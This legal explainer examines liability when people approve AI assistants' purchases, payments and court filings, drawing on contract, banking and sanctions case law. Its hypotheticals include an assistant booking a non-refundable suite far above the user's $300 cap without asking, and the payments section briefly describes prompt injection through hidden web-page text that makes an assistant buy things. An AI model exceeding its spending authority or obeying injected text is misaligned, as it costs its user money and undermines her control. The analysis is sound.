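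A buyer who saw "1,000" but didn't take it in wasn't aware of any gap in her knowledge. Under the Restatement, ordinary carelessness doesn't by itself prevent a party from cancelling, provided she acted in good faith and dealt fairly. So she might still be able to cancel if the supplier should have noticed the mistake, but a court could also decide that she should bear the risk because she approved the number.

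### When the seller is software too

It is hard to say what a supplier had reason to know if none of its employees saw the order. Singapore's highest court faced a more extreme version of this problem when two parties' programs made contracts that nobody on either side knew about until afterward.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges, leaving very few orders on the exchange. The system then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose software lacked enough market data and had switched to a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. In 13 trades, the customers bought about 309 ether, worth roughly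 12 bitcoin, for more than 3,000 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts rested on a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. Deliberately ignoring an obvious mistake counts as knowing. If the other party should have known but didn't, a court can set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

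In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal looked to the programmer's knowledge, from when he wrote the program until the contract was formed. The knowledge of anyone running the program during that time also counts, so that nobody can discover a mistake and leave the software on to exploit it. The court asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. B2C2's programmer had set the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened. Quoine lost on this point by four judges to one, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

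If an American court took the same approach to the toner order, it would ask what the people who wrote or ran the supplier's ordering system knew. This could reward suppliers for not checking, because a supplier that accepts every order automatically can say that nobody knew, while one that sends unusual orders to a clerk will soon have someone who knows that 1,000 looks wrong. Suppliers would probably find it harder to avoid the Restatement's "reason to know" test this way, because a court can ask what a reasonable supplier would have concluded from three years of orders for 100.

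The Singapore court also distinguished a mistake about the terms from a mistake about the circumstances. The two customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but that assumption was not a term of the trades. The court compared this to an English case in which a company settled a claim after its employee got a date wrong. The settlement was binding even though the other side had noticed the mistake and stayed silent.

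Many errors by AI assistants are of this second kind. If the office manager asked for 100 cartridges and the order was for 1,000, the mistake is about the quantity, which is a term. But if the assistant misread the stock records and recommended 1,000, and she agreed, she ordered the quantity she meant to and was wrong only about how many the office needed. The Restatement's "basic assumption" might be read broadly enough to cover this, but she would still have to show that the supplier had reason to know of the mistake or that enforcing the order would be unconscionable.

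An approver differs from the traders in *Quoine* because she reviewed the order before it was placed. Those traders had agreed to let their programs deal without such a review, and the majority refused to imagine that one had taken place. Reviewing an order can also give the approver knowledge that counts against her. Suppose an assistant reports that a supplier has listed a $500 printer at $5, probably by accident, and asks whether to buy 200. If she approves, she will struggle to deny that she knew about the seller's mistake.

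The majority also assumed that the programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. AI assistants often aren't deterministic, and their programmers may have had no particular order in mind. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses this problem, but for systems that run with no human in the loop. When someone approves the order, a court can at least examine what that person knew.

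### Rules written with AI in mind

Newer rules deal with AI more directly. The UN's commission on international trade law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). Like any model law, it has no force until a country enacts it.

The model law covers any computer system "capable of" acting without necessary human review. An assistant that could buy things by itself but is set to ask first might therefore count, whereas UETA's definition depends more on how people use the program. Article 7 attributes a system's action according to whatever procedure the parties agreed on or, if they agreed on none, to the person who uses the system to take that action. An unexpected outcome alone does not prevent this. The model law does not affect any claim the user may have against the company that supplied the system.

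Under Article 8, which countries can leave out, the other party can't rely on an action by the system if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. In a sense, Article 8 is the reverse of UETA's section 10(2). It covers errors by the system but not typing errors by a person, which UNCITRAL deals with in an earlier convention.

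An approver would often struggle to meet the first condition. If her screen showed an order for 1,000 cartridges, she can hardly say that she could not have expected it. If the screen showed 100, or no quantity, she has a better argument, but she still has to show that the supplier should have realised she did not expect the order. UNCITRAL's guide says that information about how the system works may affect what a user should have expected, but acknowledges that the user may not be able to understand it.

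National laws vary. Kern's *From Code to Consent* reports that the prevailing opinion in Germany treats AI as the user's tool, so its statements bind the user if they look to the seller like a genuine commitment. The United Arab Emirates gives trading technology its own legal capacity but holds the business owner liable for what it does. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a project to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws.

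There seems to be no published ruling yet on a buyer who approved an incorrect order prepared by her own AI assistant. The arbitration organisation AAA-ICDR expects disputes over AI agents' purchases soon. Its *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* presents a paper with "The Courts Are Coming" in the title, by the organisation's president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman.

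In the meantime, businesses can settle much of this in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute had not approved as of the May 2026 draft. The toner firm could, for example, have asked its supplier to promise to hold any order more than three times the usual size until a named person confirmed the quantity by phone.

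## Payments: approving a transfer that turns out wrong

When a payment turns out to be wrong, the bank can usually leave the loss with a customer who authorized it, but often has to refund one who did not. Authorizing a payment means giving permission that makes it binding on the customer.

Suppose a traveller asks her AI assistant to book two nights in New York for at most $300 a night. The assistant books a non-refundable suite at $900 a night, or $1,800 in total. In one version, it showed her the hotel and the total, and she tapped "confirm" without taking in the price. In the other, she had given it her card details beforehand and it booked the suite without asking. Either way, she notices the next morning, cancels the room and wants her money back.

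### Debit cards and bank transfers

If the money came straight from her bank account, her rights come from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the regulation with an official commentary. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if "a person other than the consumer" initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

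A customer can lose only limited amounts to unauthorized transfers, according to eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*:

- She loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that her card or other means of access is missing.
- She loses at most $500 if she takes longer than that.
- If an unauthorized transfer appears on her statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days, she can also lose whatever goes missing after the 60 days, with no upper limit, if the bank shows that a timely report would have prevented it.

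These limits depend on how quickly she reports the problem, and carelessness doesn't raise them. Under the commentary, a customer who wrote her PIN on her debit card has the same protection as one who memorised it. *§ 1693g. Consumer liability* of the U.S. Code also requires the bank to prove either that the transfer was authorized or that the conditions for the customer to bear part of the loss are met.

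None of this helps the traveller if she tapped "confirm". She initiated the payment herself, and there will usually be a record of it. The bank would be liable if she had told it to send $1,800 and it had sent $18,000, because the statute makes it responsible for sending the correct amount. But here it followed her instruction exactly. Contract law sometimes lets a buyer undo a mistake if the seller's website had no confirmation screen, but Regulation E has no similar rule for payments.

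She has a better case if the assistant showed her a total of $600 and then paid $1,800. She can say that the assistant had no authority to make that payment, because she approved only $600. Her position is then much the same as if it had never asked her.

### The assistant that never asked

If the assistant booked the suite by itself, it had no actual authority to spend $900 a night. But under Regulation E, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the person who made it an "access device" (a card, a code or another means of getting into her account) and hadn't yet told the bank that he may no longer make transfers. Under CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, this makes the consumer "fully liable" when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority she gave. If the traveller lends her brother her debit card for $20 of groceries and he buys a $500 coat, the bank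 owes her nothing.

Lawyers disagree about whether an AI assistant should be treated like a person to whom the user has given her credentials. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an alert from the US law firm Goodwin, calls the division of losses between user and bank "largely settled". According to the alert, a user who gives her credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for the payments it makes unless she had told the bank to stop accepting that party's payments or the bank broke its own security procedures.

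The Consumer Bankers Association represents retail banks, which would benefit if Goodwin were right, but its paper *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) is less definite. It leaves open whether a consumer who authorizes an AI agent has provided an access device, and what happens if the agent exceeds its authority or an outsider takes control of it.

Part of the difficulty is that "person" in Regulation E covers human beings and organisations but not software. If a court treated the assistant as the traveller's tool, she would have initiated the payment herself. If it treated the company running the assistant as the person who paid, the exception would apply, because she gave that company her card details. If no person initiated the payment, it wouldn't meet the definition of an unauthorized transfer. She would lose in each case, so Goodwin is probably right about a simple mistake by an assistant that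 had her card number.

Her best argument depends on how the assistant pays. Some services give it a token, a substitute card number that nobody else can use. Regulation E defines an access device as something "that may be used by the consumer" to start a transfer. If she could never have used the token herself, she can argue that she never handed over an access device and that the company running the assistant paid without authority. No published ruling seems to address this argument.

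Hacking can also make it unclear who made a payment. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorized if someone obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. A thief who steals the traveller's bank password from her assistant fits that description fairly well. But a dishonest seller might hide text on a web page that makes the assistant buy something, an attack known as prompt injection. The seller never obtains her password or card number, because the assistant uses them for him. The bank would attribute the payment to the assistant she gave those details to, while she would attribute it to the seller.

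### Banks write their own terms

Some American banks have restricted AI agents without waiting for the question of liability to be settled. Albu (2026) reported in October, in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, that Citi does not let outside AI agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there. JPMorgan Chase said it would block them too. Bank of America said it was limiting their access while it worked out who would be liable for payments they authorize. It also said a human should approve money leaving an account.

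In November, several banks told customers they were on their own if an agent made a mistake or a hacker took it over, according to *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026). Wells Fargo also told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026).

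Under Regulation E, a bank's agreement can lower a customer's liability for an unauthorized transfer but can't raise it, and the statute voids any waiver of the rights it gives consumers. So a term about agents' mistakes may only repeat what the access-device exception already provides. A term about hacked agents is more doubtful, because if a court finds that the transfer was unauthorized, the bank has to refund the customer regardless of what she agreed to. The terms may still save banks money if customers who read them don't bother to file claims.

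Bank of America prefers human approval, which would require the traveller to confirm the booking. This would protect her if she read the screen and noticed the price. If she didn't, the bank would have a record of her approval and she would have lost her best arguments.

### Credit cards

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, limits a consumer's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. As with debit cards, the card issuer has to prove authorization. But it can prove this by showing that the user had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", whereas the definition in Regulation E refers only to actual authority. A user has apparent authority if the cardholder's own conduct would lead a reasonable outsider to believe that the user had permission.

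In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company had let a pilot use its fuel card only for certain flights, but he charged about $89,000 of fuel for others. A federal appeals court in New York held the company liable because giving him the card made him appear to have its permission, and fuel sellers couldn't have known about the limit.

The hotel in New York was in a similar position, because it received valid card details with the booking and was not told about the $300 limit. Goodwin thinks apparent authority arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions. The Consumer Bankers Association calls the question "at best, unclear", and courts developed the doctrine for people rather than software. If the traveller confirmed the booking herself, apparent authority is not at issue, because she used her own card.

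Credit cards offer another way to get the money back, regardless of who clicked. A cardholder can dispute a charge for goods or services that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Under the official commentary, delivery of the wrong quantity is a valid ground. She has to write to the issuer within 60 days of the statement, and the issuer can't collect the disputed amount while it investigates.

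This would help her if the hotel gave her a smaller room than the one on the booking. It is harder to use when the hotel offers the suite her assistant ordered. She could say she never accepted the suite, since she cancelled at once, but the hotel would reply that the rate didn't allow refunds. Goodwin expects many consumers to try anyway, and warns merchants about "buyer's remorse dressed up as a Regulation Z dispute". Merchants generally bear the loss when such a dispute succeeds.

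PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds to dispute an AI agent's purchase. The difference came up in November 2026 at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. The traveller's chances of disputing her purchase successfully may therefore depend on which card she saved in her assistant.

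Visa, Mastercard and the other big card networks add their own protections, including policies under which cardholders pay nothing for unauthorized transactions. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that AI agents looking for lower prices will route payments through newer systems that lack these policies, such as those based on cryptocurrency. A customer who confirms a payment of $1,800 may check the price and the seller but not notice that the assistant has switched to a payment method that makes a refund less likely.

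### What a signed mandate proves

A bank can see what an AI agent spent but not what the customer told the agent to buy, a problem that Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed in a speech in September 2026. Banks have long had to check that the person paying is entitled to do so, and PYMNTS's *Fed’s Waller Says AI Shopping Changes What Banks Need to Authenticate* (2026) describes AI as adding another layer to that check. According to webindia123's *Agentic commerce could significantly reshape payments as adoption scales* (2026), Waller also said people would need to trust how these systems handle authentication, liability and fraud before more autonomous transactions become widespread.

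Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is meant to supply the missing record. It uses "mandates", which are cryptographically signed digital records. The user's device produces the signature by combining a secret key it holds with the exact contents of the record. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if a single character of the record has changed.

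In the protocol as Google announced it, if the traveller is present to approve the hotel booking, she and the seller both sign a "cart mandate" listing the items and the price. If she wants the assistant to book without her, she signs an "intent mandate" in advance, which might set a limit of $300 a night. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the traveller was present.

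If the assistant then booked a $900 suite, she could use an intent mandate to prove that it broke her instructions, which would support a claim against the company that runs the assistant. The mandate would be less useful against her bank if she paid by debit card, because the access-device exception covers people who exceed their authority.

If she signed a cart mandate for $1,800, her signature would mostly help the hotel and the bank, which could use it to prove that her device approved this suite at this price and that nobody altered the record afterward. It wouldn't prove that she read the cart, that the price was easy to see, that the suite was what she wanted, or even that she was the one holding the phone.

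Vague instructions also cause disputes. A signed request for "a good hotel" proves only that the user used those words. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets every condition its user set but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. The mandate would show that the agent followed its instructions, though any experienced traveller would have known that the ticket was useless. Goodwin expects such disputes to depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

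### Making the agent's provider pay

At the Clearing House conference, an enforcement attorney from New York said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Such a rule would give providers a reason to prevent these errors, and they are in a better position to do so than a bank that sees only the payment. But the rule would be hard to apply to a purchase the user confirmed, because the provider could say the confirmation was an instruction.

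The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on July 21, 2026, comes close to addressing this problem. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would require large online platforms to let users send AI agents to act for them, and would impose duties on those agents that nobody can waive.

Warner's discussion draft from June, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would bar an agent from managing a user's purchases or financial accounts in a way that conflicts with her directions or reasonable expectations. The agent would also have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records that she can see on request. An assistant that booked the $900 suite on its own would break the first rule.

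If the traveller had confirmed the booking, the provider would argue that she had given a new direction. Under the draft, no "form of user consent" can waive the duties, so her confirmation wouldn't excuse an agent that had prepared the booking carelessly, though it would still be evidence of what she had directed.

Even then, she might not get her $1,800 back. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the duties, and the bill holds a provider responsible for its agents' violations only if there is a pattern of them. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address when an agent can legally bind its user, or how to divide losses when an agent acts without authorization. The bill was still before the Senate Commerce Committee when the firm wrote. Product liability law might give her a claim against the provider, but such a claim raises separate problems.

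### Europe: the bank has to show the amount and the payee

European Union law gives the traveller a better chance of noticing the price. Under the second Payment Services Directive, an online payment usually requires strong customer authentication, which combines two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code that approves the payment becomes invalid if either changes.

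So if the assistant's summary said €600 and the hotel's charge was €1,800, the traveller would normally see the higher figure on a screen that the assistant didn't write. This check is useful, but it covers only two facts, and the screen may not mention the dates or the cancellation policy.

The directive also separates authentication, which shows that someone used the right credentials, from authorization, which means that the payer consented to the payment. If a customer denies having authorized a payment, her bank must prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment properly, but that record doesn't necessarily prove that she consented. For example, a thief may have watched her enter her code before stealing her phone. If the payment was unauthorized, the bank generally has to refund her by the end of the next business day, though she may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all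 of it if she was grossly negligent.

A traveller who admits that she tapped "confirm" can't use this rule, because she consented. She may do better if the assistant acted alone. The directive gives a payer eight weeks to request a refund of some payments that she authorized in advance without knowing the exact amount, if the seller initiated the charge and it was more than she could reasonably have expected. If she had let the assistant store her card with a booking site, and had always paid about €300 a night before, she could argue that a charge of €1,800 qualifies, but not if she had approved that exact amount.

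Wrong account numbers are another likely mistake. If an assistant fills in the wrong number and the user approves it, the bank has carried out the payment correctly under the directive, although it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the payer of any mismatch before she approves a transfer. If she ignores the warning, she will have trouble getting a refund.

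### Britain: refunds for authorized payments

In March 2018, Fiona Philipp transferred £700,000 in two payments from her Barclays account to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Fraudsters had persuaded her that this would keep the money safe. Barclays telephoned her before each payment, and she confirmed that she wanted to go ahead. After she learned of the fraud, she sued the bank for failing to stop her.

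In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's instructions. If the instruction is clear and comes from the customer herself, the bank doesn't have to consider whether the payment is wise, even if someone has deceived her. Earlier cases had required banks to make inquiries before paying, but the court explained that this duty applies when an agent gives the instruction on the customer's behalf. For example, a bank should make inquiries if there are signs that a company director is using his authority to steal from the company.

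That reasoning could matter for AI assistants. The bank can rely on the customer's instruction if she confirms the payment. But if her assistant sends the instruction alone and the payment looks very unusual, she might argue that the bank should have asked whether the assistant had authority. English courts would first have to decide whether to treat software like a human agent in this context.

The court left it to regulators and Parliament to decide whether banks should refund victims of these scams, and they have since required refunds. Since October 7, 2024, banks have had to reimburse people who were tricked into making certain bank transfers within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. A bank can refuse to reimburse customers who were grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable. The customers authorized these payments, but the regulator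 decided banks should pay anyway, partly to give them a reason to prevent fraud.

Philipp's payments would not have qualified, because they went abroad. An ordinary mistake by an AI assistant would not qualify either, since the rules apply only when someone has deceived the customer. The traveller would have a stronger claim if a fake hotel website fooled the assistant and she then approved a bank transfer to the fraudsters, because they deceived her too.

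### When a business pays

The consumer rules don't protect the toner firm, because Regulation E covers accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, governs commercial payment orders. It lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure for checking that payment orders are genuine, such as a code, a phone call to a named employee or a rule that two people must approve each payment.

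If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the firm even if nobody at the firm authorized it. The firm isn't bound if it proves that the order came from an outsider who didn't get the means of sending it from the firm's staff, systems or other sources under its control. An AI assistant with the firm's login wouldn't count as such an outsider. So it makes little difference to the firm's dispute with its bank whether the office manager approved a payment or the assistant used her code to make it on its own.

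The bank has to choose a sensible security procedure. In 2009, thieves used stolen login details to withdraw about $589,000 from the account of Patco Construction, a company in Maine. Patco's bank had asked security questions for every transaction above $1. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), a federal appeals court found the procedure commercially unreasonable. Asking the questions so often had given malicious software more chances to record the answers. The bank's system had also flagged the payments as highly suspicious, but nobody there acted on the warnings.

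Article 4A deals separately with genuine orders that contain a mistake, such as the wrong amount or payee, or a payment sent twice. The bank bears the loss if it and the firm had agreed on a procedure for detecting such errors, the firm followed the procedure, the bank did not, and the procedure would have caught the error. Otherwise the firm has to pay the bank and try to get the money back from whoever received it.

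PYMNTS's *Why the Fed Thinks B2B Payments Are Already Built for Agentic* (2026) reports Waller's view that business purchasing may suit AI agents because it tends to follow explicit rules. Article 4A gives a firm a reason to share some of those rules with its bank. To rely on the security procedure, the bank must also obey any written agreement or instruction restricting which orders it can accept. The toner firm could agree in writing with its bank that the bank will reject any payment above $10,000 to an office supplier unless a director calls. If the bank then accepted an unauthorized $50,000 payment to a supplier without that call, it would have trouble holding the firm to the payment, even if the order came with the right code.

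### Citibank's three approvals

Citibank handled payments on a loan of about $1.8 billion that a group of lenders had made to the cosmetics company Revlon. On August 11, 2020, it meant to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. The easiest way to do this in its loan software, Flexcube, was to enter the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan and redirect the principal to an internal Citibank account.

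To redirect the principal, a user had to enter the internal account in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund". A contractor in India filled in only the first. A colleague checked his entry, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval, writing that it looked good and that the principal was going to the internal account. All three believed that one field was enough. The software then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, which they expected because they meant to pay the interest. The warning didn't include the amount. Citibank mistakenly sent the lenders nearly $900 million of its own money.

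Flexcube was not an AI system, but its users had the same problem as someone who approves an AI agent's command without being able to see its effect. They could see the settings but not the sum that was about to be sent. Having three users did not help much, because they shared the same wrong belief about the software and were likely to miss the error together. If three people each miss an error one time in ten, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand, but only if their mistakes are independent.

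Citibank accepted that it had made the payment but argued that the lenders had to give it back. Someone who pays money by mistake can usually recover it, even if they were careless. But New York law makes an exception for a creditor that received money it was owed, did nothing to cause the mistake and had no notice of it. Some of the lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million, and Citibank sued.

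In February 2021, Judge Jesse Furman ruled for the lenders. They had received exactly what Revlon owed them, and he thought it would have been almost irrational to suspect that one of the world's most sophisticated banks had sent nearly $1 billion by accident. A federal appeals court reversed him in September 2022. It held that the exception protects only a creditor who is entitled to the money when it arrives, and the loan was not due until 2023. It also held that the lenders had reason to investigate, because Revlon was in serious financial trouble, its loan was trading at a small fraction of its face value, and nobody had sent the advance notice that the loan agreement required for an early repayment.

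If the toner firm's assistant prepares a payment to a stranger's account and the office manager approves it, the firm can demand the money back under the same general rule, though this won't help if the stranger has spent it and disappeared. But if the approved payment is for an overdue invoice that the firm had meant to hold back for a month, the supplier can probably keep the money, because the firm already owed it. Since the Revlon case, loan agreements have commonly included a clause that requires lenders to return mistaken payments, even if they believed the money was theirs.

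## Lawyers who sign court filings drafted by AI

A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court promises that she has checked it, so it matters to the court whether she did. A bank, by contrast, rarely needs to know whether a customer checked a payment before approving it.

### What the signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a document certifies that existing law supports its legal arguments, or that she has a non-frivolous argument for changing the law. She certifies this to the best of her knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The test is objective, so honestly believing a bad citation is no defence if a competent lawyer would have checked it. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same standard to clients who sign court papers themselves.

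The Supreme Court had explained two years earlier why the duty is personal. Ray LeFlore, a lawyer suing Marvel and others for copyright infringement, signed papers alleging that the defendants had forged his client's signature. The trial judge found that the claim had no factual basis and that LeFlore had not investigated it sufficiently. He imposed a $100,000 sanction, which he eventually split between LeFlore and his law firm. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Court held that only LeFlore could be sanctioned, because the rule then referred to "the person who signed". Justice Scalia wrote that the signing lawyer's responsibility is not a "team effort", and that he can't leave the checking to a trusted subordinate or a partner. By signing, a lawyer also represents that he has applied his own judgment.

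Justice Marshall dissented. He thought a court could hold both the lawyer and the firm accountable, and that a firm with its own money at risk might supervise its lawyers better. Since a 1993 amendment, a court that finds a violation must hold the firm jointly responsible, except in exceptional circumstances. The amendment did not change the signer's own duty, and judges still quote *Pavelic* when a lawyer says that a colleague was supposed to check.

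### From one brief to more than 2,000 rulings

The first widely known AI case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a brief for a client who was suing an airline over an injury, and ChatGPT invented at least six court decisions. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca, who had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years, didn't look up any of the decisions. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find them, the two men stood by the citations and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the two men and their firm $5,000 jointly. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge did so partly because they had "doubled down" instead of promptly correcting the record.

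Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, started that database in 2025. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, usually fake citations, and some in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. It leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and accusations that no court took up.

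Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in the database in October. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The database recorded a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases. Among the lawyers' cases with a dollar figure, the median was $3,000.

The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, and stood at 117 partway through the fourth quarter, when Robert wrote. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI. The latest figures may still rise as he finds more rulings, and some errors may have become harder to spot. A federal appeals court had already observed in February that the errors were now often false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, so the database can't show what share of those filings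 contain errors.

### Signing what a colleague wrote

In May 2025, William Cranford, a lawyer at the firm Butler Snow, drafted two motions for a former Alabama prisons commissioner whom a prisoner was suing. His supervisor, Matthew Reeves, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. Cranford checked the additions for typos and grammar mistakes, then signed and filed the motions. He didn't know that Reeves had used AI, and he didn't normally check citations that his supervisors added. William Lunsford, the head of their practice group, let Cranford put Lunsford's name on both motions. Lunsford hadn't read one of them. He had scanned the other and replied within about 15 minutes that he had no changes.

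In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded three lawyers over five false citations, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, because she thought the usual modest fines weren't deterring anyone. They also had to send her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their other pending cases, according to the ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers off case*.

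Cranford's case is the most important for anyone who approves work without knowing that AI prepared it. The motions concerned discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence, and Rule 11 doesn't cover discovery motions. So Manasco had to rely on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or its equivalent and is normally much harder to establish than carelessness. She found that Cranford had made no effort to check the citations, when even a spot check would have exposed them, and held that this was equivalent to bad faith.

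In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the firm pointed out that real cases supported the same legal points. Manasco called this "a stroke of pure luck" and gave the lawyers no credit for it, but did not sanction the firm itself. Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023 and required written permission to use it for research. After the error was discovered, it paid another law firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, and that review found no other fakes. If Rule 11 had applied, the firm would have shared responsibility unless the circumstances were exceptional, and good policies might not have been enough to excuse it.

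The clean review also suggests that trusting his supervisors had worked well for Cranford for years, so it is understandable that he kept doing it. But he could have checked five citations in a few minutes, which makes his trust harder to excuse than that of an engineer or auditor who signs for far more than one person could check.

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a Kansas judge dealt less severely with a similar group of lawyers. Five lawyers had signed two briefs in a patent case. One of them, Sandeep Seth, had written most of the disputed argument and twice asked ChatGPT for supporting cases. In one request, he told it to write an order in his side's favour as if it were a judge. The other four did not know he had done this. Judge Julie Robinson held that all five had violated Rule 11 and based each lawyer's sanction on their part in the violation.

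| Lawyer | What he did | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Seth, co-counsel | Used ChatGPT and checked nothing | $5,000 fine, removal from the case, and an order to report himself to state regulators |
| Christopher Joe, lead counsel | Read neither brief | $3,000 fine and an order to set up checking procedures at his firm |
| Kenneth Kula, senior counsel | Read neither brief and was on holiday abroad when they went in | $3,000 fine |
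| David Cooper, local counsel | Read both briefs, checked no citations and filed them | $1,000 fine |
| Michael Doell, junior lawyer | Drafted other sections and made small edits to Seth's work | None |

The figure for Cooper comes from Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*.

Joe and Kula argued that their firm banned AI and that they had no reason to suspect Seth, who worked elsewhere. Robinson replied that they could have avoided the risk by not signing. She also thought a ban was inadequate without training or a checking procedure, particularly at a firm that files briefs with outside lawyers whom the ban doesn't cover. In her view, the violation was failing to check, and using AI for research was not wrong in itself.

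Doell's superiors had not expected him to review the substance of Seth's work, and Seth had 30 years' experience. Robinson said the superiors had put Doell in an "untenable position". She still found that he had broken the rule by signing without making a reasonable inquiry, but she imposed no further sanction. This is a useful way to treat a junior approver because it holds the signer responsible while placing most of the blame on the people who could have arranged a proper check.

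This is hard to reconcile with Cranford's treatment in Alabama. He too was deferring to his superiors, yet he received the same sanction as the supervisor who had used ChatGPT. Cranford was more senior than Doell and had filed the motions himself, which may explain part of the difference, but judges also disagree about how severely to sanction a lawyer for signing such a filing. Robinson cited a Wyoming case, *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), in which the drafter paid $3,000 and the other signers $1,000 each. In an Oklahoma case from the same year, a lawyer who hadn't signed paid $2,000, twice as much as one who had signed without reviewing the document.

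### Trusting a chatbot, or a client

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, decided by the California Court of Appeal in September 2025, a lawyer wrote his own drafts, asked ChatGPT to improve the writing and ran the result through other AI tools to look for errors. He filed the briefs without reading the final versions. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were made up. He said he hadn't realised that ChatGPT might add or invent citations. The court fined him $10,000 and said that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file. It refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side's lawyers hadn't noticed the fakes either.

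Asking a second chatbot to check citations is a weak safeguard if it also answers without looking them up. Software that compares each citation with a database of real court records is much better. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that do this.

English courts don't use Rule 11, but lawyers there have a duty not to mislead the court. In *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a trainee barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a claim she drafted against a London council. The law centre that instructed her didn't check them. She denied using AI to write the claim, but the High Court rejected her explanation of where the cases came from. Another judge had already ordered her and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. The High Court decided her conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings,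 which can end in prison, but referred her to her regulator instead. It took into account how junior she was and doubts about whether anyone had supervised her properly.

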